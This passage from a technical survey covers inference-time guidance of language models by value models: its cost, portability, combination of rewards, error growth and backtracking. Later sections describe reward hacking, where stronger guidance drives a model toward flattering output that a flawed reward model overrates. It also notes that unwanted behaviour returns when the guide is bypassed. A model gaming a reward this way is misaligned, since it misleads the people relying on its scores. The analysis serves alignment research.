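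Guidance is slower when its computations have to run in sequence. Liu and colleagues timed an implicit and an explicit guide on Llama 2 70B. The implicit guide, which steers each token with a tuned and an untuned 7-billion-parameter model, adds only about 20% to the computation but slowed generation considerably, because both small models have to run before the base model can move on. The explicit guide, which chooses among four 30-token chunks, quadruples the amount of generated text but added little time, because the chunks are generated in parallel and the guide runs only at the end of each. Choosing among chunks also gave better responses, so Liu and colleagues suggest that using the explicit guide alone may be more efficient in practice.

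These timings are for a lightly loaded machine. On a busy server, other users' requests fill the spare capacity, so the computation in the first table is a better indicator of the overhead.

A separate guide also takes up memory. Hu and colleagues compared best-of-N with a version that adds sparse steering and so needs fewer samples for the same quality. They ran one request at a time on an H200 GPU:

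| Base model | Time, best-of-N (s) | Time, with steering (s) | Memory, best-of-N (GB) | Memory, with steering (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.5 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.5 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 14.6 |

The memory figures for best-of-N are only slightly larger than the base models' weights, so they appear to leave out the model that ranks the responses. An operator could load that model after the responses are generated, whereas a token-level guide has to stay in memory throughout generation.

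Guidance is also harder to deploy. A fine-tuned model runs on standard serving software, but a guide has to run between the base model's prediction and the choice of token. Einbinder and colleagues sped up their filter by adapting vLLM, a widely used serving program, to run it, but it still slowed as the number of candidates rose. Deployment is harder still with a closed model. When Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, they had to request new probabilities for every token, so a 200-token answer would take about 200 requests.

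### Showing text before it is finished

Chat services usually stream a response, displaying it as the model generates it. Fine-tuned models and token-level guidance both allow this, since each token is final once chosen. Best-of-N can't show anything until it has finished and scored all N responses. If the samples are generated in parallel at 70 tokens per second each, the user would wait almost six seconds for the first word of a 400-token answer.

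Block-wise guidance can display each block as soon as the guide has picked it. With 32-token blocks, the first text would appear after about half a second plus the time for scoring. This works only if the method keeps only one continuation at a time. Liu and colleagues keep two partial responses after each round, so the system could display a block only once both contain it.

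## Whether one guide serves other models and other preferences

The break-even calculations for fine-tuning assume that each guide serves one base model and one preference, so reusing a guide would change them. A developer who replaces the base model twice a year has to fine-tune each new one, but might be able to keep the old guide. A new preference might need only a second guide, or a different strength for the first. Mudgal et al. and Han et al. both count this flexibility among the main advantages of a separate guide.

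### Moving a guide to another base model

A plain value predicts the reward of what one particular model would write next, so it may be wrong for another model. In the short-story example, "slow" was worth 3 and "dull" only 1, because the base model usually suggested a cut only after "slow". A better model might suggest a cut after either word, which would make both worth 3. The old guide would still score "slow" higher, and at λ = 1 it would raise that word's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. This would add 0.33 nats of divergence without increasing the reward.

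Some differences between models don't affect how well a guide transfers. If the new model earned exactly one point more than the old one after every candidate, the gaps between the values would stay the same, and the old guide would steer it as well as a retrained one. The guide transfers poorly when the new model is much better at continuing from some candidates than from others.

Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q guides for PaLM 2-XXS and used them, without further training, on two other models from the same family. One guide lengthened the responses of PaLM 2-S, and the other made PaLM 2-XS more helpful and harmless. Both did about as well as best-of-N, the strongest baseline, which needs no transfer because it ranks the new model's own finished responses. The dialogue result is slightly surprising, since guidance had fallen short of best-of-N on the original model.

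The experiment didn't include a guide trained specifically for PaLM 2-S or PaLM 2-XS, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by using a guide trained for another model. Length is also an easy case, because making the end token less likely lengthens the text of almost any model. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a value model can remain useful after its base model is replaced, and the same kind of guide also worked on a DPO-tuned version of the original model.

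Han and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B with a guide built on Pythia 1B, but they had trained the guide on the larger model's responses. Their result shows that a guide can be smaller than its base model, but it doesn't show that a trained guide works on a different base model without retraining. The small tuned pairs that steered 70-billion-parameter models come closer to transfer, because nobody had trained them for those models.

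### Steering a closed model

Han and colleagues also guided GPT-3.5, whose weights they could not access. The task was to turn a request for a home into a series of commands for a property-search program, such as setting the location, maximum price and number of bedrooms. They collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 requests and trained a 1-billion-parameter value model to predict whether the search would succeed. At each step they got the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's API, added the weighted values and took the token with the highest total.

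| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone (% successful) | With the guide (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the commands | 17.4 | 27.9 |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8 | 84.5 |

A single worked example helped far more than the guide did, but the guide's contribution rose from about 10 points to 22 once the example was in the prompt. This is probably in part because the guide can choose only from the five tokens that the interface returns, and the example made the right token more likely to be among them.

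Success in this task is easy to check, so the result is weak evidence about tone or helpfulness. The method was not compared with best-of-N, which needs no token probabilities. The operator also depends on the provider, because the method stops working if the interface stops returning probabilities. If the provider replaces the model behind the interface, the guide has to work with a model it was not trained for.

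### Matching vocabularies

Language models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently. This difference matters little for a value model that reads a text and outputs one number, because it can split the candidate text into its own tokens. This let a Pythia guide steer both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Block-wise guidance also avoids the problem because it compares stretches of ordinary text.

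Other designs are less portable. A guide that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass needs an output for each of the base model's tokens. Emulated fine-tuning needs the probability of the same token under three models. The safety filter of Einbinder and colleagues reads the base model's hidden states, so it would need retraining for any other model, even one with the same vocabulary.

BlendIn, a method from Gan and colleagues, averages the next-token probabilities of a base model and an aligned guide. When the two models come from different families and their vocabularies don't match, BlendIn uses only the tokens they share, about half or more on average, and renormalises the probabilities. This makes averaging possible but excludes good tokens that only one of the models has.

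### Pairings that make results worse

Even a guide with compatible tokens may suit one base model and not another. Gan and colleagues measured this with Nudging, in which an aligned language model supplies the next token whenever the base model's prediction is uncertain. Before any tuning, Llama 3.1 8B solved 11 of 100 grade-school mathematics problems alone, 59 with Gemma 3 1B as its guide, and 58 with Llama 3.2 1B, but only 27 with Qwen3 1.7B, the largest of the three guides. Its fine-tuned version solved 87.

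They looked for a way to predict which pairs would work. For each pair, they recorded how often the guide's proposed token was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens, and found no significant correlation with performance on any of six benchmarks. With only nine pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to reach significance, so the test rules out a very strong relationship but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

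Weighting the guide by its confidence did not fix the bad pairs. BlendIn sets each model's share of the final probability by its confidence, with a small bonus for the guide when the guide's token is also plausible under the base model. On the full test sets, it improved on Nudging by at most two percentage points, well within the margins of error, and the Llama model with the Qwen guide stayed at 29% on mathematics. Gan and colleagues advise trying each pair on a small sample first and distrusting a guide that has to intervene very often.

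Specialised base models bring a further difficulty. A later paper, *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026), used general-purpose models to guide Mathstral 7B, a model tuned for mathematics. It blended each guide's probabilities with Mathstral's, as in BlendIn, and tested the result on the same kind of grade-school problems. The last column counts responses that contain the right answer but end with a different number.

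| Guide | Right final answer (%) | Right answer, but not at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Ministral 8B (same family) | 76.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7 | 61.3 |

None of the guides helped, and Qwen3 8B made the results much worse. Yet the two columns add up to 89.0% with Qwen3 as the guide and 90.5% for Mathstral alone, so the guide barely harmed the mathematics. Mathstral normally stops once it has the answer, but the guide made the end token less likely, so the text ran on and the scoring program took a later number as the answer. A person would probably have found the right answer in the middle of the text.

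The Llama and Gemma guides also overrode the end token in 99% of responses, but accuracy fell by only about three points, so suppressed endings don't predict the damage either. Gan and colleagues conclude that choosing a better guide isn't a reliable remedy. They steer the base model's hidden states instead, so the base model still sets the token probabilities.

All of these guides were complete language models with their own writing styles. A value model doesn't generate text, but it could cause the same problem if it had learned to predict higher rewards for longer responses, because it would then lower the probability of the end token. The helpfulness guides of Mudgal and colleagues did lengthen responses. None of these studies paired a value model with a specialised base model, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

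### Adding plain values

For several preferences at once, the usual goal is a weighted sum of rewards, such as w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The plain value of this sum is its average over the base model's rollouts from the prefix, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s)

A developer can train a separate guide for each reward and choose how to weight them during decoding. This works because the guides estimate values for the same rollouts from the same frozen model. It would fail for two value networks from separate PPO runs, since each would estimate values for a different tuned model.

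Mudgal and colleagues used such a sum to penalize length in their dialogue experiment, ranking blocks of text by the helpfulness value minus a multiple of the length value. They could adjust the trade-off between length and win rate by changing the multiple, without retraining. They tried the combination only with block-wise CD-FUDGE, so the result is not evidence that sums work token by token.

Han and colleagues trained a separate value model for each of their three summary goals, then added the values with equal weights. The combined guide improved all three qualities. It beat both PPO trained on the sum of the rewards and Rewarded Soup, which trains one PPO model per reward and averages the models' weights.

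Rewarded Soup shows that fine-tuning doesn't always have to start again when the weights on different preferences change. So Mudgal and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that methods such as PPO could not do their length experiment without retraining. The only evidence that adding values works better is one comparison, at equal weights, against PPO models that were hard to train.

Each extra preference also adds computation. With 20 candidates per step and guides as large as the base model, every token takes 61 passes with three guides, compared with 21 for one. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reduces this by merging the weights of the value models into one network. A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so the merged guide only approximates the sum of the separate models' outputs.

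### Why soft values don't add

Suppose that after prefix A, the base model is equally likely to write a helpful, rambling response or a brief, useless one. The first gets a reward of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, and the second gets the reverse. If each reward has a weight of one half, both responses get a combined reward of 0.5, so the soft value of the combined reward is also 0.5.

The separate soft values are much higher, at 0.93 each when η = 0.1, because a guide for helpfulness alone, or for brevity alone, could steer towards a high-reward response nearly every time. Their weighted sum is also 0.93. Suppose prefix B always leads to a response that earns 0.7 for both helpfulness and brevity. Adding soft values would rank A above B, although B's combined reward is 0.2 higher. Plain values would rank the two correctly.

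Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, explain the error in the setting of robot control. The sum assumes that the best results for both rewards are achievable at the same time, so it can be too high but never too low. They also derive the exact correction. For text and equal weights, it becomes

C(s) = −η ln Σ √( q₁(z) q₂(z) ) e^(−C(s + z)/η)

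where q₁ and q₂ are the next-token probabilities of the ideal steered model for each reward, and C is zero for a finished response. Subtracting C(s) from the summed soft values gives the right answer. If the two steered models agree everywhere, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and no correction is necessary. After prefix A they want opposite things, and the correction is 0.43, which brings 0.93 down to 0.50.

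The correction is hard to use. It depends on the weights and on everything that might follow, so it requires training another network. Hunt and colleagues add that it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two rewards.

Simply adding two value functions is sometimes acceptable. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, prove a limit on the resulting loss that depends on how much the two policies differ. They added two soft value functions to get a robot arm to stack Lego blocks while avoiding a tower, two goals that seldom conflict. The method is less suited to long responses because, according to *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the sum is exact when one step remains and the error grows with the number of steps.

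Learning the whole distribution of each reward separately, as Q♯ does for a single reward, would not solve the problem. After prefix A, each reward equals 1 for half the responses. The same is true after a prefix where half the responses earn both rewards and half earn neither, but there the combined soft value really is 0.93. To tell these prefixes apart, a guide has to learn how often the rewards occur together, which means training on both at once.

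Implicit values have the same flaw, since a tuned model's log-ratio is at best a soft value minus a constant. In the experiments in *Merge and Guide*, explicit value models often produced better trade-offs between preferences than implicit ones. The paper attributes part of the gap to a model tuned for humour, whose training was unstable and ended early.

Developers who expect to change the weights therefore have a reason to prefer plain values, even though these don't account for later guidance. The two-branch tree and prefix A support opposite choices, and no experiment has compared the two errors on the same combination of preferences.

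### A strength setting for each user

Users who agree on what counts as formal may still want different amounts of formality, and changing the guidance strength can adjust the amount. Han and colleagues trained one guide for formality and another for brevity, and had Llama 2 7B write one-paragraph explanations of subjects such as data compression and fruit wines. The average word count fell steadily as they increased the strength of the brevity guide. As they increased the strength of the formality guide, the text went from chatty, with emojis, to technical.

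PPO would need a separate training run for each setting. A service with one guide could instead store a number for each user, or several numbers if it adds the values of several guides. Prompting offers similar control with almost no overhead, and Han and colleagues present this number as a supplement to prompting that makes fine adjustments easier.

The effect of a given strength setting, such as 40, depends on the topic and on how much the base model's possible continuations differ, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of words. Brevity and formality are also unusually simple preferences that a program can measure directly. The formality result consists of example responses, and neither test involved asking users whether they got what they wanted.

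### Letting a requirement set the weights

Combining preferences with hand-set weights has a similar weakness. An operator who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.6 still knows very little about how harmful the responses will be. Several methods instead calculate the weight from a requirement.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) borrows the idea of satisficing from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often maximise one thing and accept anything good enough on the rest. Its method, SITAlign, maximises the value for a main reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value for each secondary reward above a threshold. It calculates how much weight to give each secondary reward at every token.

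Suppose two tokens, X and Y, are equally likely. X has a helpfulness value of 0.9 and a safety value of 0.3, and Y has 0.5 and 0.8. Guidance towards helpfulness alone, at λ = 5, gives X a probability of 0.88 and an expected safety value of 0.36. To raise expected safety to a threshold of 0.5, X's probability must fall to 0.60, which requires a weight of about 0.64 on safety. If both tokens had safety values above 0.5, the safety weight at that step would be zero.

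Solving for the weights exactly at every token would be slow, so SITAlign approximates them, and the text may fall short of the threshold. To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge responses that a reward model had scored from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored above −12 harmless. The test used only 20 responses for each of six score ranges.

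On safety-related prompts, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding, which uses fixed weights. Multi-objective decoding was more harmless, however, so the two methods balanced the two goals differently, and giving harmlessness a lower weight in multi-objective decoding might have closed much of the helpfulness gap. SITAlign also needs a lot of computation because it estimates values as Transfer Q\* does. With ten candidates and two rewards, it generates at least 20 completions for every token. Its starting model was already tuned for helpfulness.

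Lagrangian reward augmentation, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, calculates a single weight in advance. The operator sets a limit on average harm. The base model then writes several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and separate models score every response for helpfulness, r, and harm, c. For a trial weight μ, each response counts in proportion to

e^((r − μc)/η)

The average harm under these weights estimates the harm an ideally steered model would produce. This average never rises as μ increases, so a binary search can quickly find the smallest μ that meets the limit, reusing the same stored responses at each step. For Llama 3.2 3B, the search found μ = 0.6. In best-of-N tests, lower values exceeded the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

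The calculation is for whole responses, so 0.6 is only a sensible starting point for token-level guides and doesn't guarantee that harm stays within the limit. Even for whole responses, the limit applies to average harm, so a system could meet it while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. It could also exceed the limit if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting weights, but they don't analyse how well this works.

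*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) requires neither weights nor thresholds. At each step it looks for the choice that does best under the least favourable weights, in effect raising whichever value is lowest. This protects a preference that a fixed weighted sum might sacrifice, but it requires comparable scales. The zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary, yet adding 5 to every harmlessness score could cause the method to stop raising harmlessness.

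## What happens when the value model is wrong

Any guide, whether borrowed, combined or trained for the job, relies on approximate scores. The value model can mispredict a response's reward, and the reward model behind it can misrepresent what people want. Steering can also lead the base model to prefixes unlike those in the value model's training data, where the value model's predictions are least reliable.

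### How accurate the scores are

Mudgal and colleagues' value models scored the preferred response higher in about 63% of pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. The test used finished responses, whose value equals their reward, so a perfect value model would have matched the reward model. The eight-point gap is therefore prediction error, even though value should be easiest to predict when the response is finished.

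Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Another possible cause is that the value models were trained on Reddit conversations, while the test pairs came from the Anthropic HH dataset. Mudgal and colleagues call good accuracy on this test "necessary but not sufficient", since guided decoding also requires accurate scores for unfinished text.

More accurate predictions seem to produce better guidance, though the evidence here is only three data points. Han and colleagues trained value models on 32,000, 64,000 and 96,000 examples. As the training set grew, the mean squared error on half-finished responses fell from 0.852 to 0.811 and then 0.676, while the average reward of the guided responses rose from 0.287 to 0.355 and then 0.411.

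Even the best of these models had a typical error of about 0.8 points of reward, but this figure overstates the error that matters when choosing between two tokens. Part of it comes from the check, because the mean of ten sampled completions is only a rough estimate of the true value. Errors shared by all the candidates also don't affect the choice, which depends only on the differences between their values.

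### How exponential reweighting magnifies an error

Suppose every predicted value is within ε of the true one. The errors do the most damage when the guide overrates one group of tokens by ε and underrates all the others by ε, which multiplies the odds of the overrated group by e^(2λε). If that group should have had a probability of 1/(1 + e^(λε)), it gets e^(λε)/(1 + e^(λε)) instead. The difference is

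tanh(λε/2)

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proves a limit on how much probability an error of a given size in the value model can shift at a single token. At λ = 2, an error of 0.1 can shift at most about 10% of the probability. At λ = 10, it can shift up to 46%, enough to take a group of tokens from 27% to 73%.

In the earlier three-token example, guidance at λ = 5 gives the best token, C, a probability of 0.63. If the guide underrates C by 0.1 and overrates A and B by 0.1, C's probability falls to 0.39, which is almost exactly the worst case. Raising λ therefore makes the steered model follow the guide's predictions more closely, whether they are good or bad.

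At a strength of 5, which Han and colleagues used in one experiment, an error of 0.8 could move up to 96% of the probability from some candidates to others. Their guidance could hardly have worked if errors of that size had raised the values of some candidates and lowered those of others. Most of the error they measured was probably the same for all candidates or came from the rough estimates used to measure it.

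With a value filter, an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the three-token example, an error of 0.1 changes nothing if the threshold is 0.35. If the threshold is 0.45, the same error can exclude B, which should have 75% of the probability after filtering. The filter is more robust than reweighting when few values lie near the threshold, but it can be much less robust when many do.

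Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the value model by adding random noise to its predicted values at every step. The table shows the percentage of responses judged harmless with no added noise and with the most noise, which varied twice as much as the predicted values normally did within a response.

| Prompts | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
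|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The filter scored higher than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels and three sets of prompts. But it was already ahead without noise, and at the highest noise level its score had fallen more on average (2.7 points) than Controlled Decoding's (1.0 point). Most of these changes are within the margin of error. The test ran Controlled Decoding only at λ = 0.2. With values between 0 and 1, that strength changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so bad values could do little harm at any one step. The experiment shows that the filter tolerates noise fairly well, but it provides little evidence about how noise would affect strong reweighting.

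### How small errors add up

An error too small to notice at one token can matter over a whole response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a base model writes strings by choosing a, b or c with equal probability at each step. A string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and the guide multiplies each letter's probability by the estimated chance of earning that reward. The ideal steered model would write a and b equally often.

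If the guide overestimates that chance by 10% whenever the latest letter is an a, the steered model writes the letter a 52.4% of the time. This misplaces 2.4% of the probability for one letter, about 19% for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 letters, and 98% for 10,000 letters. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the misplaced share grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length until nearly all the probability is misplaced.

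All of these strings still earn full reward, but they are less varied than they should be. In another of the paper's examples, the error lowers the reward. The base model writes zeros and ones at random, the reward is the share of ones, and the ideal steered model writes a one 73% of the time. If the guide's scores lag one token behind, both candidates always receive the same score, so the steered model writes ones only half the time. This happens even though no score is off by more than a factor of two.

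Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, bound how much these errors can accumulate. They score each prefix by its exponentiated soft value, which should equal the average score one step later. If the two never differ by more than a fraction ε, then T steps of guidance misplace at most 2Tε of the probability. To keep this bound to at most 10% for a 200-token response, ε can be no more than 0.00025. With ten sentence-length steps, 0.005 would be enough.

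A trained network is unlikely to meet the token-level requirement everywhere, but guidance often works anyway. The bound covers the case where all the errors push in the same direction, while real errors can partly cancel. Zhu and Lu also prove that, on the hardest problems, any sampler that can only draw continuations and look up scores must do an amount of work that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). Over 200 steps, that factor is about 4 when ε is 0.01 and about 330,000 when ε is 0.1.

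### Deleting tokens and keeping several drafts

Ordinary guidance can't undo a choice, even if later scores reveal that it was bad. VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, can delete tokens as well as add them. It repeats three operations:

1. With probability one half, leave the text as it is. This keeps the process from oscillating and is needed for the proof.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the score of the extended prefix. Give deletion of the latest token a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
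3. Draw one of these options in proportion to its weight.

When the scores are exact, the weights of the next tokens add up to the score of the current prefix, so VGB deletes as often as it adds. If an earlier token was a bad choice, the continuations score lower and deletion becomes more likely, so late information still helps. In the example with the lagging guide, VGB deletes a zero in 65% of its moves from that point but deletes a one in only 41%.

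The strongest guarantee for VGB requires the exact reward of every finished response and a score for every unfinished prefix that is within a fixed factor of the correct one. The operator can then bring the output distribution as close to the ideal one as they want, however long the response. The number of steps grows at least with the square of the length, so a response of 200 tokens could take tens of thousands of steps.

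This doesn't contradict Zhu and Lu's result, because the second condition is much stronger than it looks. It rules out cases where errors of 10% between neighbouring prefixes multiply into an enormous error over 200 tokens.

An operator can meet the condition on finished responses by scoring them with the reward model. VGB then corrects the value model's errors relative to the reward model, but not the reward model's own mistakes.

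Rohatgi and colleagues also give a far weaker guarantee for scores that are accurate only on average. For a 200-token response, even if the average error is zero, it allows most of the ideal model's responses to become up to 96,000 times rarer (the figure depends on how many responses the guarantee has to cover). They show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful results from a limit on the squared error of soft values alone. Regression minimises squared error, so a value model trained this way can have a low training loss and still lack the accuracy that the theory requires.

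Implicit values avoid part of the problem because they are always exact values for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of error doesn't grow with length. They suggest this explains why implicit values worked better than explicit ones for adjusting single tokens in the Integrated Value Guidance experiments.

The experimental evidence for backtracking comes from small, checkable tasks. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the ideal mix of test lengths better than ordinary guidance did, but the two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests. VGB usually needed more computation. The experiments also stopped at the first complete response, which is faster but loses the guarantee.

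*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) collected prefixes after which a small language model had made a mistake on the next token. Continuing from them in the usual way gave a correct result 33% of the time. Deleting the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%, so the problem had evidently started several tokens before the visible mistake. The researchers chose these prefixes because they led to errors, so a system that has to detect problems itself would gain less.

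*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps many drafts at once. It extends every draft by one step, weights each by how much its score rose or fell, and draws the next set of drafts in proportion to these weights, so it tends to copy good drafts and drop bad ones. The paper's guarantee requires the scores to be accurate only on average, but it also requires a limit on how much any one step can improve a draft's prospects. If one step can at most double those prospects, the bound requires 8 million drafts to get within 10% of the ideal distribution over 200 tokens, even with perfect scores.

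Practical results were much better than that. With 32 drafts, the method beat best-of-32 on most of the 500 competition mathematics problems. However, Golowich and colleagues found that more accurate scores didn't go with more correct answers, and often went with fewer. This fits poorly with the trend Han and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a mathematics problem needs only one right answer, so a search can succeed even if it reproduces the ideal distribution badly.

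### Prefixes the value model has not seen

Developers usually measure a value model's accuracy on text that the base model wrote without guidance. Zhou and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee accuracy on the prefixes that guidance produces, so Q♯ collects new data under the current guide.

The mismatch grows quickly with guidance strength. At a divergence of 2.5 nats, a typical guided response is about 12 times as likely under guidance as under the base model. At 10 nats, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so a test set of a few thousand ordinary responses may contain nothing like it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee good sampling based only on small average error on the base model's text. Their weaker guarantee for VGB instead measures error on the ideal steered model's text.

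An overestimate can also lead to more errors. If the value model overrates an odd phrase, the language model writes it more often, and the value model must then score text that is further from the training data. Collecting new responses under guidance exposes such mistakes, provided the reward model scores those responses correctly.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Even a perfect value model can make responses worse if the reward is flawed. Suppose a base model writes ordinary responses 79% of the time, good ones 20% of the time and flattering nonsense 1% of the time. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.5. Exact guidance gives these averages:

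| Guidance strength | Measured reward | True quality | Share of flattering nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 6 | 1.24 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.44 | −0.76 | 88% |

As guidance strength increases, the measured reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks at a strength of about 3 and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Guidance at low strengths mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones, but at high strengths it favours the few responses that the reward model overrates.

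Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare choosing the highest-scoring response to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of 16 scores then overstates the quality of its response by about 1.8 points on average, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5.

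The paper's main theorem covers best-of-N and exponential reweighting of whole responses. According to the theorem, true quality changes direction at most once as either method gets stronger, so it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper describes reward hacking as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, since quality may never decline. The theorem also allows any bounded measure of true quality, which looks too broad. If true quality rose and fell several times as the measured reward increased, its average could also rise and fall several times as the method got stronger.

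If true quality has a single peak as guidance gets stronger, the best strength would be easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a set of responses with both measured and true rewards to find the setting at which true quality stops improving. But an operator would have to get the true rewards from people or from a much better judge, and the best setting could change with the kind of prompt.

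Another recommendation is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-N draws from the N samples with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward, instead of always keeping the highest-reward sample. Best-of-Poisson runs ordinary best-of-N with a random number of samples. If rewards are spread evenly over their range, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average reward. It therefore optimises the measured reward efficiently, but the operator still has to know when to stop optimising.

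Sriraman and Block address the stopping problem for best-of-N with a variant whose performance doesn't fall as N grows. The variant limits how far selection can move towards responses that the base model rarely writes, because these are more prone to reward hacking. The limit still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the more common choice where steady performance as N grows isn't essential.

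Combining several reward models can reduce the errors themselves. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for how much true reward is lost by using a flawed reward model, and uses it to explain why combining reward models helps. If four models made independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores would halve the typical error. Averaging can't remove errors that the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

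Most of this work is about selecting complete responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that few inference-time methods explicitly address over-optimisation. For token-by-token guidance, the usual precautions are still to limit divergence and use a separate judge.

### The same flaw under fine-tuning

Guidance steers decoding toward the reward it is given, whether or not that reward reflects what people want. Fine-tuning on the same reward doesn't avoid this problem. RLHF and exact guidance with soft values aim for the same distribution, so at the same strength they would exploit the reward's mistakes to the same extent.

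Fine-tuning and guided decoding can differ in how far they move from the base model's usual text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how high reward goes with real quality early in training, until the model reaches unfamiliar kinds of text where superficial features dominate the score. Fine-tuning can make such text common even if the base model almost never wrote it. A guide that scores only the 20 most likely tokens at each step has less freedom, though many small changes can still add up to a large one. The conciseness test of Han and colleagues, in which PPO seemed to exploit the reward model, is consistent with this, but it covers only one task and one PPO set-up.

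Guidance is easier to correct once someone notices the problem, because the operator can lower λ, but that doesn't help if people look only at the reward.

### What guidance leaves unchanged

Freezing the base model's weights protects the knowledge stored in them. Han and colleagues report that their guided model kept more of its ability to answer medical questions than the DPO model did.

Guided decoding leaves the base model's unwanted tendencies in its weights. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, 93.5% of responses were harmless with the value model, but only 76% were harmless without it. The base model's behavior returns if someone runs the weights without the value model, an operator turns it off, or a software fault bypasses it.

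When a guided model does well on a test, the result is evidence about the base model and guide together, at the guidance strength and on the kinds of prompt tested. It doesn't show that the base model has lost the ability or tendency to write harmful text. It also doesn't show how the base model would behave in situations the guide's reward doesn't cover, such as a request for insecure code when the guide has learned only to avoid insults. To find out, evaluators have to test the base model without the guide as well.
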